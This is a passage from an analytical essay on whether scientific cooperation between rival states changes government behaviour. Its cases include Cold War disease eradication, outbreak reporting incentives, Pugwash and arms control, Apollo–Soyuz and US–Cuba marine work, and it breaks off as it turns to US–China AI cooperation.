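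At least one of the health officials may also have worked on the biological weapons programme. Igor Domaradsky, a scientist who helped direct the programme, wrote in his memoirs that Zhdanov, who had proposed eradicating smallpox, later chaired the council that guided its research. Officials like Venediktov, who dealt with vaccine supplies, may well have had nothing to do with the weapons makers.

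The vaccine donations were generous, but in Kydd's terms they were a weak signal of Soviet intentions, since a government without a weapons programme would have made them too. An offer to open Biopreparat's laboratories would have been a strong signal.

The United States also deceived the Soviet Union about biological weapons while the two countries' doctors were working together against disease. It had renounced such weapons in 1969, but American agencies fed Moscow false information suggesting that an offensive programme still existed. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), his testimony to Congress, the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg called this effort "patently counterproductive". But he concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it did not cause the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Soviet intelligence never found a site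 in the United States where such work could have been going on.

### Why a government might not report an outbreak

Most cooperation on disease today is surveillance, which means collecting reports of illness and passing them on quickly enough for others to act. The International Health Regulations, which have bound almost every state since 2007, contain the basic rules.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
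|---|---|---|
| A clinic or laboratory notices unusual illness and tells its superiors | Local health staff | Immediately |
| The government decides how serious a reported event is | Health ministry | 48 hours |
| The government notifies the WHO if the event may concern other countries | A designated national office | 24 hours after the assessment |
| The government answers the WHO's questions about rumours and press reports | The same office | 24 hours for a first reply |

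A government must always report some diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. For others, it asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must report the event. A government faces no penalty for failing to report.

Much of the silence about outbreaks arises because the country that announces one bears the cost, while its neighbours share the benefit. In an invented example, announcing an outbreak costs a government 10 in lost trade and tourism but allows it to stop the disease. If it says nothing, there is a nine in ten chance that the outbreak dies out at no cost, and a one in ten chance that it spreads and costs the country 60. Silence then costs the country 6 on average, so a government that considers only its own losses will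 keep quiet. If an outbreak that spreads would also cost its neighbours 100, silence costs the region 16 on average, and the region would be better off with the announcement.

Governments have other reasons for secrecy. Local officials may hide an outbreak from their own capital for fear of losing their jobs. A government may want to hide that an illness came from a military laboratory, as at Sverdlovsk. Or a country may think it gets nothing in return for sharing. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

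A regional network can reduce what a government loses by disclosing an outbreak, because officials can warn their neighbours privately. The government in the example will give a private warning if it stops the outbreak just as well as a public one and the loss from giving it is only 2. It has to trust its neighbours not to close the border or announce the outbreak, but it doesn't have to trust their armies.

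### Israel, Jordan and the Palestinians

The Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance was a harder test than most of whether joint work against disease builds trust between rivals. Health officials and academics from Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority founded it in 2003, during the second Palestinian uprising. Two American organisations, Search for Common Ground and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, helped bring them together and find money. The partners started with food poisoning, because the three populations bought food from many of the same sources. They agreed on common laboratory methods, trained staff together and compared their figures.

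The consortium proved useful in emergencies. When bird flu reached poultry in Israel, Gaza and Jordan in early 2006, officials exchanged information and an Israeli laboratory tested Palestinian samples, even though Hamas had just won the Palestinian elections and Israel was cutting official contacts. In spring 2009, only three months after Israel's war in Gaza ended, the partners conferred and coordinated their response to a new swine flu soon after it was first reported.

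The consortium survived several crises and gave health officials a way to communicate when other contacts were failing. These are the two lowest levels of result. There is no evidence that it influenced a military decision, and Israel and Hamas fought again in 2012, 2014 and 2021. Israel and Jordan had already been at peace for nine years when the consortium began, so it did not cause that peace.

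The consortium has published little about its work since the Hamas attack of October 2023, and it is unclear how much of it still functions. The main test of cooperation on disease since then did not involve it. In July 2024 laboratories found poliovirus in sewage from Gaza, and the next month a laboratory in Amman confirmed that it had paralysed a baby. The WHO and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, negotiated with Israel and Hamas to pause the fighting in one area at a time, and health workers vaccinated about 560,000 children in the first round. Israel had reason to agree, since the virus could have reached its own soldiers and children. The pauses held well enough for the vaccinators to work, but the war went on for another year.

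### The Mekong

Health officials from Cambodia, China, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam began a similar network in 1999, and their ministers signed an agreement in 2001. China takes part mainly through the two provinces nearest the Mekong. Staff at paired border posts tell each other about outbreaks without waiting for their governments to exchange letters, and teams from two countries can investigate together. When the first Lao patient with bird flu went to a Thai hospital in 2007, the two countries cooperated on the case.

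The network's members include former enemies. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 and fought a border war with China in 1979. But those conflicts had ended by the early 1990s, well before the network began, so the network may have benefited from the peace.

Thailand and Cambodia provide a better test of whether the network prevents fighting, because they still dispute part of their border. Their troops clashed repeatedly between 2008 and 2011. In July 2025, five days of fighting killed dozens of people, and fighting broke out again that December. More than twenty years of contact between health officials along that border did not prevent the 2025 fighting.

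### The United States and China after SARS

China first made a serious attempt to cooperate with the United States on epidemics after it mishandled severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the government did not tell the WHO until February 2003 and understated the number of cases until April. SARS infected about 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. The government dismissed its health minister, invested in disease control and became more willing to accept foreign help.

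Over the next decade, the CDC built up its office in Beijing, trained Chinese field investigators and helped improve influenza surveillance. The results were visible in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on the day the government reported the first cases to the WHO, and sent samples to the United States within weeks.

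The cooperation then weakened along with the relationship between the governments. The *New York Times* reported in August 2018 that China had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year. The United States also cut its CDC staff in China from about 47 in January 2017 to about 14 by early 2020, according to Reuters. An American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency left in July 2019, and nobody replaced her.

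#### Would a larger office have changed anything?

Five months later, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with a new pneumonia. Bao-Ping Zhu, who had once held the epidemiologist's post, told Reuters that an expert in that job could have helped governments respond much sooner. Someone with friends in the Chinese agency might have heard rumours before the official announcement on 31 December. Even a short head start could have mattered, since Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Nature* that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its restrictions one week earlier.

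But the Chinese agency seems to have been badly informed. George Gao, its director, reportedly learned of the Wuhan outbreak from messages circulating online on 30 December, because local officials had not used the reporting system that China built after SARS. An American working there would probably have learned little more than Gao. On 3 January 2020 the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish information about the virus without permission. A team in Shanghai released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January without official approval, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day. China also did not accept American offers that month to send experts.

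The American response gives further reason for doubt. Gao spoke to the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, in the first days of January, so Washington was already in direct contact with Beijing. The United States then lost most of February because the CDC's test was faulty. A larger office might have brought a warning some days earlier, but it could not have made either government act on it.

The good record of 2013 may be due to the office's larger size at the time, but relations were also better then, and China's leaders wanted to show that they had learned from SARS. There have been too few outbreaks to separate these causes.

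#### The quarrel over origins

The Covid-19 pandemic worsened relations between the United States and China. President Donald Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army had brought it to Wuhan. Reuters later found that the American military had begun a secret social media campaign in 2020 to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines. During the Cold War, some Soviet virologists had wrongly suspected the Americans of a far worse plot over polio.

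In early 2021 a joint team of Chinese and foreign scientists worked in Wuhan to investigate the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19. It reported that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data, and China refused the next stage of the investigation. In June 2025 a WHO expert group found that most of the available evidence favoured a natural origin. It could not exclude a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the information it had requested. By then the White House had published a web page blaming a leak, and China had published a white paper pointing to the United States.

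Joint research could not settle where COVID-19 came from because each government had a stake in the answer. If the virus came from a laboratory, China would face demands for compensation, and if it came from a market, China would still have to explain its early silence. The same incentives that discourage a government from reporting an outbreak also discourage it from opening its files afterwards.

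### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

WHO's members negotiated a treaty to avoid repeating this experience. According to WHO, the assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and it is legally binding on states that ratify it. In the committee vote the day before, 124 states voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Iran and Israel. The United States did not attend.

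The agreement cannot take effect yet because the members left its hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", for later. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, as The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) explains. The annex is meant to set out how countries will hand over samples and genetic sequences, and what they will get in return. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers are to offer the WHO 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and drugs during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

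WHO member states missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex to the pandemic agreement, and the assembly extended the talks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates were still discussing in September which laboratories and databases should take part and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the agreement's lack of firm commitments to share technology and intellectual property, which has brought the argument over sharing them back into the annex talks.

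The main division is between countries that expect to provide samples and countries whose companies expect to use them. African states want samples and data to stay in national or regional hands until a manufacturer signs a contract that promises benefits, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Others argue that companies can get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied in November 2026, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." India, speaking for South-East Asia, also insisted that access and benefits must have equal weight. India and Pakistan had fought 18 months earlier, and India was still refusing to take part in the Indus Waters Treaty. They agreed in Geneva because both wanted affordable vaccines, and their agreement is not evidence that relations had improved.

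After that session, the members said they still aimed to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO) on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, justified it partly by accusing the WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan about Wuhan at the end of 2019. In October 2026 the United States was one of three countries to vote against a United Nations declaration on pandemics, according to Raw Story's *'They are going to kill us'* (2026). World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) reported that the CDC's director, Erica Schwartz,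 had objected to the declaration's "divisive ideologies" and to the unresolved dispute over pathogens and patents.

The US withdrawal has also weakened the WHO, which cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and has lost about a quarter of its staff. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports these figures in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. 林 also writes that in May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but there was no record of any payment 17 months later.

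The United States and China can still exchange samples and warnings directly, but they no longer both belong to the WHO, which acted as an intermediary between Washington and Moscow. The WHO sent Horstmann to check the Soviet polio trials when Americans doubted them, and gave Henderson and Venediktov a programme that belonged to neither superpower. In the next epidemic, if scientists in either country doubt the other's data, no organisation to which both countries belong will have the job of sending someone to check it.

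## Have contacts between rival scientists changed what governments do?

The doctors who ended smallpox worked on a problem that had little to do with the conflict between their governments. Other Cold War scientists met to discuss nuclear weapons, which were central to that conflict. Their governments had a practical reason to listen, because leaders needed scientists to work out whether one missile could hit another, or whether an instrument could distinguish a bomb test from an earthquake.

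Meetings between scientists from rival states changed policy only if scientists on one side changed the minds of scientists on the other, who then took their new views to people in power. Those people must also have made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Historians can usually document the meetings and sometimes the change of mind. For the later steps, they often have little evidence except that the decision followed the meetings.

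### Detecting nuclear tests

In the late 1950s the main American objection to a ban on nuclear tests was that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing underground. In 1958 President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to ask scientists whether anyone could detect such cheating. Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed on a worldwide network of about 170 land stations that could usually distinguish an earthquake from an underground explosion of five kilotons or more, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the site of any tremor that remained in doubt.

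The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The talks opened on 31 October, and neither superpower tested a nuclear weapon from early November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Government decisions rarely follow a meeting of scientists so closely, but both governments had sent the experts because they were already considering a ban, and the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own tests that March. The experts gave Eisenhower an argument to use against the officials who opposed him.

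Their agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 American officials told the Soviet side that new underground tests had shown the network to be weaker than the experts had thought. American physicists then calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would shake the ground up to 300 times less. Soviet scientists suspected the Americans of looking for a way out. A second group of experts ended 1959 in open disagreement, and Eisenhower publicly complained that politics had guided the Soviet experts.

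At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, which they called black boxes. The proposal reached Khrushchev within months, and that December he offered President Kennedy three of the stations on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year.

It did not lead to a deal, because Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections. Khrushchev felt deceived because he believed the Americans had privately signalled that about three would be enough. Historians trace this misunderstanding to several informal conversations, including one between Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and a Soviet scientist.

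The treaty that the two governments signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, and it needed no black boxes or inspectors. Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, commissioned a literature review on Pugwash and judged that it made a fairly strong case that the conferences influenced politics, above all this treaty. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) also warned that the privacy of the meetings makes them hard to study. Both leaders had reasons to want an agreement that did not come from scientists, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them less than a year earlier and the Soviet Union was breaking with China. The scientists' clearest effect was that their failure to agree about underground tests helped to keep those tests legal.

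### Missile defence

Pugwash's reputation depends more on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two small systems for shooting down incoming missiles. American scientists had argued since the early 1960s that such defences were dangerous, an idea that seems counterintuitive at first.

Suppose that two hostile countries have 1,000 missiles each, and that whichever strikes first can destroy 90% of the other's. The victim would still have 100 to fire back, and fear of those deters an attack. Now suppose both countries have a defence that can stop 100 missiles. It would do little against a full attack of 1,000, but it would stop all 100 of the survivors. Each country could then hope to escape retaliation by striking first, and each would know that the other could hope so too, so a crisis would be more likely to end in war. The obvious way to restore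 the threat is to build more missiles. A country with 2,000 would have 200 left after an attack, and 100 of those would get past the defence.

For years, Soviet leaders did not accept the case for limiting missile defences. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made that case to Premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that there was nothing wrong with weapons that protected people. His government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

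The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), drew on Russian archives and interviews to argue that scientists and peace activists at times played a crucial role in Soviet decisions like this one. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an evaluation written in 2022 for people who fund unofficial diplomacy, went through his argument step by step. The evidence gets weaker along the way:

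| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists persuaded Soviet ones | The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after credited private meetings in between. | Strong |
| Soviet scientists told their leaders | Some had personal access to Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin, but almost no record survives of what they said. | Weak |
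| Leaders believed the argument | Soviet officials used it in public and in private talks, perhaps only to show that they were ready to negotiate. | Weak |
| Leaders would have refused a treaty without it | They had other reasons to sign, and nobody knows how much each counted. | Disputed |

The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, identifies two of the persuaded scientists as Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. He writes that after talks in 1964 they helped persuade their government. Soviet leaders were certainly paying attention by 1967, when a leading scientist and a military official in their Pugwash delegation disagreed in front of foreigners about whether to limit missile defences. That December, Soviet officials attended a smaller Soviet–American study group that had grown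 out of Pugwash.

One of Evangelista's best archival sources has an obvious bias. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), which he introduced, he describes a September 1972 report in which Millionshchikov set out what 15 years of Pugwash had achieved. Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued state support, so he had good reason to make the conferences sound influential.

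#### Who carried the idea to Moscow?

The argument against missile defence could have reached Soviet leaders without Pugwash. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traced it to a group of American strategists and scientists whose ideas Washington adopted as the basis for negotiations. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. Adler's study is one of the best-known applications of the theory of epistemic communities, but the community it describes was American. If American officials were making the same argument at Glassboro and in the arms talks that began in 1969, the Pugwash scientists may only have repeated it.

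Rani replies that Soviet scientists had reason to trust the argument more when it came from colleagues they had known for years. American officials and journals discussed missile defence in terms of American interests, while the scientists at Pugwash could argue from interests that both sides shared. This plausibly explains how the Soviet scientists changed their minds, but it explains less about Kosygin and Brezhnev, who heard the argument from both sources.

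Soviet leaders may not have needed to believe it. By the early 1970s their own interceptor programme was in trouble. If they had concluded that the technology would not work, they gave up little by limiting it and gained an agreement with Washington. Rani thinks this explanation and Evangelista's are about equally likely, yet still counts the case as a major success for unofficial diplomacy. A reader who commented on the evaluation objected that these two judgements are hard to reconcile, which seems right.

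American officials did not need to share the scientists' reasoning either. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, senior officials under President Nixon valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet strategic threat. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues more generally that people supported the treaty for disarmament, stability or military advantage, and that it succeeded because it served all three purposes.

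The treaty also did little to slow the arms race. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. The treaty's main benefit was political, since it was part of the first limits the superpowers negotiated on their strategic weapons, and it made later talks easier.

The Pugwash scientists gave up some independence to gain access to their governments. The Soviet government chose its delegates and watched them, and some of the Americans stayed in close contact with the White House so that foreign colleagues would take them seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an official advisory board to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. Scientists with no ties to government would have been freer to speak, but officials would have had little reason to listen to them. Historians remain cautious about Pugwash's overall effect. Kraft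 (2018) writes that remarkably little is known about the impact of groups like Pugwash, and Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, call the organization's impact on world politics modest.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The argument about underground tests returned in the 1980s. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, halted Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused. His administration said that nobody could verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit both governments had accepted in 1974.

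In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that let American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists do the same near the American site in Nevada. The first station in Kazakhstan was recording by July. For most of the previous 30 years, Soviet governments had treated proposals of this kind as a cover for spying.

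The rock beneath Kazakhstan was important to the dispute about cheating because it is old and hard and carries seismic waves much better than the rock in Nevada, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal. A tremor of magnitude 6.1 implies a bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than three times the limit, under a formula fitted to Nevada, but only about 160 kilotons under one fitted to Kazakhstan. American officials already allowed for part of this difference, but they disagreed about how much to allow, and the answer determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating. Measurements made in Kazakhstan helped to settle the disagreement.

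Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who arranged the agreement for the Academy, advised Gorbachev directly. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, call him the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's success in ending the arms race. They were his friends, writing shortly after his death, and Thomas Cochran had led the environmental group's side of the seismic project. It is also unclear how much Velikhov changed Gorbachev's mind. Gorbachev had already said in January 1986, four months before the agreement, that he would accept inspections on Soviet territory, and Velikhov and the Americans gave him a quick way to show he meant it.

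The offer was a fairly credible signal, because a government hiding oversized tests would have been reluctant to let foreign instruments so close. Better information removed one of the Reagan administration's stated objections to a test ban, but the administration did not want a ban whatever the instruments showed, and the United States went on testing until 1992. The Soviet Union also kept some control, making the Americans switch off their equipment during explosions when it resumed testing in February 1987.

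The two governments later did the same kind of work. In 1988 each let the other's specialists measure one of its nuclear explosions from close by, and in 1990 they agreed on detailed rules for checking the 1974 limit, which let that treaty take effect. The scientists' project had shown that putting instruments on the other side's territory was practical. This probably made the governments' measurements easier to accept, though Gorbachev was by then allowing inspections for other treaties.

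Another decision of those years followed a scientist's advice. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, told an international forum in Moscow that Reagan's planned missile shield would never amount to much, so Gorbachev should stop making cuts in nuclear weapons depend on limiting it. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, whose author had helped to organise the forum, the Soviet leadership endorsed that view two weeks later. The treaty abolishing medium-range missiles followed in December. The speech may have influenced the leadership, but the timing would also fit a decision that was already under way.

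### The weapons laboratories

Many American and Soviet bomb designers first met during the joint measurements of 1988, and they used these contacts when the Soviet Union broke up three years later. In February 1992 the directors of Russia's two main weapons laboratories visited their American counterparts, Los Alamos and Livermore. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, then flew to the closed city of Sarov.

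The laboratories began joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields in 1993. Protecting plutonium and highly enriched uranium was more urgent. The Soviet system had relied on closed cities and guards who feared the state. By then the guards often went unpaid, and many sites had no exact record of what they held. From 1994 American and Russian specialists installed fences, detectors and accounting systems at dozens of sites, largely with American money.

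Few contacts between rival scientists have changed what a government does so directly, and the scientists started much of the work while diplomats were still negotiating. But the two countries were hardly rivals when the work began. Russia needed the money, and both governments feared that terrorists or a third state would get the material.

Cooperation between American and Russian nuclear laboratories shrank as relations between the two governments worsened, and two decades of friendship between their weapons scientists did not delay this for long. In 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons secrets, the United States tightened access to its laboratories. Russia's security services were already restricting visits to Russian ones. In 2013 the governments replaced the agreement that had covered most of the American aid with a narrower one, and signed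 a new agreement on nuclear research. The United States froze the research agreement in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. At the end of that year Russia told the Americans that it would end most of the remaining security work on its territory, and in October 2016 it formally suspended the research agreement as well.

### Apollo–Soyuz

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and over 44 hours the crews visited each other, shared meals and carried out experiments. It was the best-known joint project of the Cold War, though neither side had an urgent practical need for it.

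*Working with the “Enemy”* (Fewer, Ma and Coraiola, 2025) uses archives, memoirs and oral histories to study how American and Soviet engineers and crews who distrusted each other managed to work together. It distinguishes between two settings. The official one, supervised space, consisted of meetings that the governments planned, scripted and monitored in the two space agencies' buildings. Anyone who wanted an extra meeting had to ask in writing four weeks ahead, with an agenda and a list of names. Soviet engineers sometimes refused American data because accepting it would have meant handing over equivalent data in return. American visitors assumed that their Soviet hosts had bugged their rooms, and a pool table appeared after some of them complained to each other about not having one.

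Free space was anywhere the participants could talk without officials listening, such as homes, restaurants and the cosmonaut Alexei Leonov's art studio. There they argued about politics, drank together and told each other things their agencies kept secret. At a Georgian restaurant, Leonov told Tom Stafford, the American commander, that he had almost died on his 1965 spacewalk, a fact the Soviet authorities had covered up.

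Fewer and colleagues argue that the project succeeded because people brought solutions from "free space", outside the official meetings, back into those meetings. They call this translation work. At a party, Stafford and a Soviet cosmonaut found that they understood each other best when each spoke the other's language, since people speak a foreign language slowly and clearly. The crews then adopted this as the rule for the flight.

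In another of their examples, the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a space station in August 1974, and Soviet officials said that it had never been meant to. Stafford privately warned a Soviet general that American intelligence knew this was false and that a leak from Congress would end the joint mission. The Soviet side soon acknowledged the malfunction, and when another launch failed the following April, it said so at once. The conversation had made Soviet officials more open, though on a matter where openness served their own project.

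Of the 201 sources in Fewer and colleagues' study, 133 are oral histories, 120 from a NASA collection and 13 from the Soviet side. The speakers were mostly looking back on a success, and those who enjoyed the socializing may overrate what it achieved. Because the study covers only one project, it can't show whether others failed despite just as much drinking together. Fewer and colleagues also set out to explain how the mission succeeded, not whether it improved relations between the governments.

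Nixon and Kosygin signed the agreement for the Apollo-Soyuz flight in May 1972, two days before the ABM Treaty, so the thaw came before the flight. Relations got worse after the spacecraft docked in July 1975. Within months, Cuban troops with Soviet weapons were fighting in Angola, and in March 1976 President Ford stopped using the word "détente". The space agencies agreed in 1977 to plan a docking between the American Space Shuttle and a Soviet station, but the plan was not carried out. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and in 1982 the United States let the space agreement lapse in protest at martial law in Poland.

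Stafford and Leonov stayed close friends until Leonov died in 2019, and a descendant of the 1975 docking mechanism joined the Shuttle to the Russian station Mir in 1995, after the Cold War had ended. As with the Israeli and Jordanian water officials, the earlier work was useful once political leaders had decided to cooperate.

#### Why the Space Station survived

The International Space Station grew out of those Shuttle flights to Mir, and it has outlasted most other links between Russia and the West since the invasion of Ukraine. One explanation is the culture of trust that Apollo–Soyuz began. Other space projects allow a test of this explanation, because they involved many of the same agencies. In 2022 the European Space Agency broke off a joint Mars mission with Russia, and Russia withdrew its launch crews from the European spaceport in French Guiana and refused to launch satellites for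 the British company OneWeb. These partners had also worked together for years, but they were able to withdraw.

Russian engines provided most of the thrust that kept the International Space Station in orbit, American solar panels supplied much of its power, and both countries had people on board. This suggests that the station survived much more because neither country could run it alone than because their crews trusted each other.

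In July 2022 three cosmonauts on the International Space Station posed with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist regions in Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked Russia. The following week NASA and Roscosmos signed their agreement to carry each other's crew members. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Revisiting 1975's Apollo-Soyuz Mission* (2025) credits this arrangement's survival to the formal institutions that grew out of the 1975 flight, but accepts that the flight was never meant to resolve the underlying rivalry. Because both sides need the agreement every few months, neither can learn much from it about the other's intentions in Europe.

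### A marine conservation project and an oil spill

Few researchers have asked why some of these contacts are more useful to governments than others. Rüland did in her study of the American–Cuban work on marine conservation. She also interviewed seven people who had worked on American–Cuban projects, seven who had worked on American–Iranian ones, and an official who promoted science diplomacy at the AAAS, the American scientific society. One of the American–Iranian projects brought Iran's system of rural health care to the Mississippi Delta.

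None of the 14 said a project had started as science diplomacy. They insisted their work was never politically motivated, and some said the authorities would shut a project down at once if anyone suspected a political agenda. Most thought such work succeeded if the scientists formed lasting relationships, whereas the AAAS official wanted it to serve a diplomatic goal. Scientists can therefore honestly report success where a diplomat would see none.

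The marine project shows how scientific contacts can open a channel between governments. From around 2000, two American conservation groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and The Ocean Foundation, worked with Cuban biologists on fisheries and sea turtles. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Cuban officials feared the oil would reach their coast. The two countries' coast guards could not talk to each other directly, so the Cubans asked the Environmental Defense Fund where the oil was. The group arranged a meeting at the State Department and pressed for a direct line. In 2011 it took a senior official of the American ocean agency to Cuba, which was very unusual at the time. After President Obama and Raúl Castro announced in December 2014 that they would restore diplomatic relations, the same official helped bring about the first environmental accord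 between the two countries in decades.

Rüland concludes that a close-knit network of experts made the difference. She lists five other conditions:

- The subject was politically harmless.
- One of the organisers was a Cuban-American who spoke Spanish and could win the trust of Cuban colleagues.
- The groups had access to officials in both governments.
- They presented cooperation as the only way to save the sea life that the countries shared.
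- Obama wanted better relations.

She adds that the groups' work alone would probably not have improved relations if the leaders had been unwilling.

Her choice of case limits what it can show. She picked a project that had already opened a channel, so she knew the outcome before she asked what caused it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 collaborations exist between hostile states and that 90 have close-knit networks, only because collaborations without them rarely last. A channel opens in nine of those 90 and in one of the other ten. The rate is 10% in both groups, so the network makes no difference. But a researcher who picks one of the ten successes at random has a 90% chance of finding a close-knit network in it, and the network will seem to have opened the channel.

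To test whether close-knit networks matter, researchers would need to study collaborations that had them but never opened a diplomatic channel. Rüland's Iranian interviewees might have led her to some of these, but she used the interviews to learn what scientists mean by success. She says that findings from one case do not generalise.

The channel's political effect is also uncertain. One of the project's two organisers told her that its contacts "planted the seeds for diplomatic negotiations". But the negotiations that restored relations were secret talks between White House aides and Cuban officials, which began in 2013 and took place mostly in Canada, with help from the Vatican. They dealt mainly with prisoners and embassies. The marine network is much more likely to have contributed to the environmental agreements that followed, including one on oil spills in January 2017. President Trump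 began to reverse Obama's opening later that year.

### Six cases side by side

*Science diplomacy and the improvement of the world order*, a wider comparison presented at a conference of historians of science in Edinburgh in July 2026, draws on existing research into six cases: Pugwash, the polio vaccine trials, Apollo–Soyuz, scientific exchanges between the United States and Cuba, the SESAME synchrotron, and "volcano diplomacy" with North Korea. The last began in 2011, when North Korea sought foreign help in studying Mount Paektu, a volcano on its border with China. In 2013, British and North Korean scientists installed seismometers around it. They published joint results in 2016, the same year North Korea carried out two nuclear tests.

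The provisional result is that international politics influences scientific cooperation much more than the other way around. According to the comparison, diplomats benefit from keeping channels open between hostile countries, and scientific cooperation is one such channel.

The six cases were also selected, but the bias differs from the one in Rüland's study. All six are standard examples that advocates use to show what science diplomacy can do. If cooperation often changed politics, the evidence should be easiest to find in them, so its absence means more than it would in six cases picked at random. Still, the review is limited by the quality of existing research, and in the case of Pugwash, the crucial conversations in Moscow left almost no written record.

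Of the six, Cuba's request for help in 2010 is the clearest example of governments using a channel. The request concerned the movement of an oil slick, and neither government had anything to gain by hiding that information from the other.

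## What scientific cooperation on AI do the United States and China have?

American and Chinese researchers have much more contact than American and Cuban researchers ever had, and some of them write AI papers together. But AI is a far more sensitive subject than the path of an oil slick, because both governments expect it to strengthen their armed forces and each has reasons to hide how capable its systems are. Most of the cooperation is therefore between universities and individuals. Official cooperation is recent, and the two governments have put little of it in writing.

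### A science agreement that leaves out AI

The science and technology agreement that the two governments signed in 1979 sets general terms for joint work, and agencies make their own arrangements for farming, health or energy. In one such project in the 1990s, the CDC and Beijing Medical University followed almost 250,000 Chinese women and showed that folic acid pills prevent a severe type of birth defect.

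Until 2023 the governments renewed the agreement about every five years. That year Republican members of Congress urged the Biden administration to let it lapse, arguing that China had used joint research for military purposes. The administration extended it twice, by six months each time, and then let it lapse in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a revised version that runs for five years from the lapse.

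According to the State Department, the revised agreement covers only basic research and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which Washington defines to include AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. It also has stronger terms on sharing data equally and keeping researchers safe. China had wanted to keep the agreement, and its foreign ministry says scientific cooperation benefits both countries.

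The agreement survived a bad period in relations, which is the lowest rung on the ladder of results. It did so by dropping the subjects that matter most to the rivalry, as realists would expect.

### Joint papers

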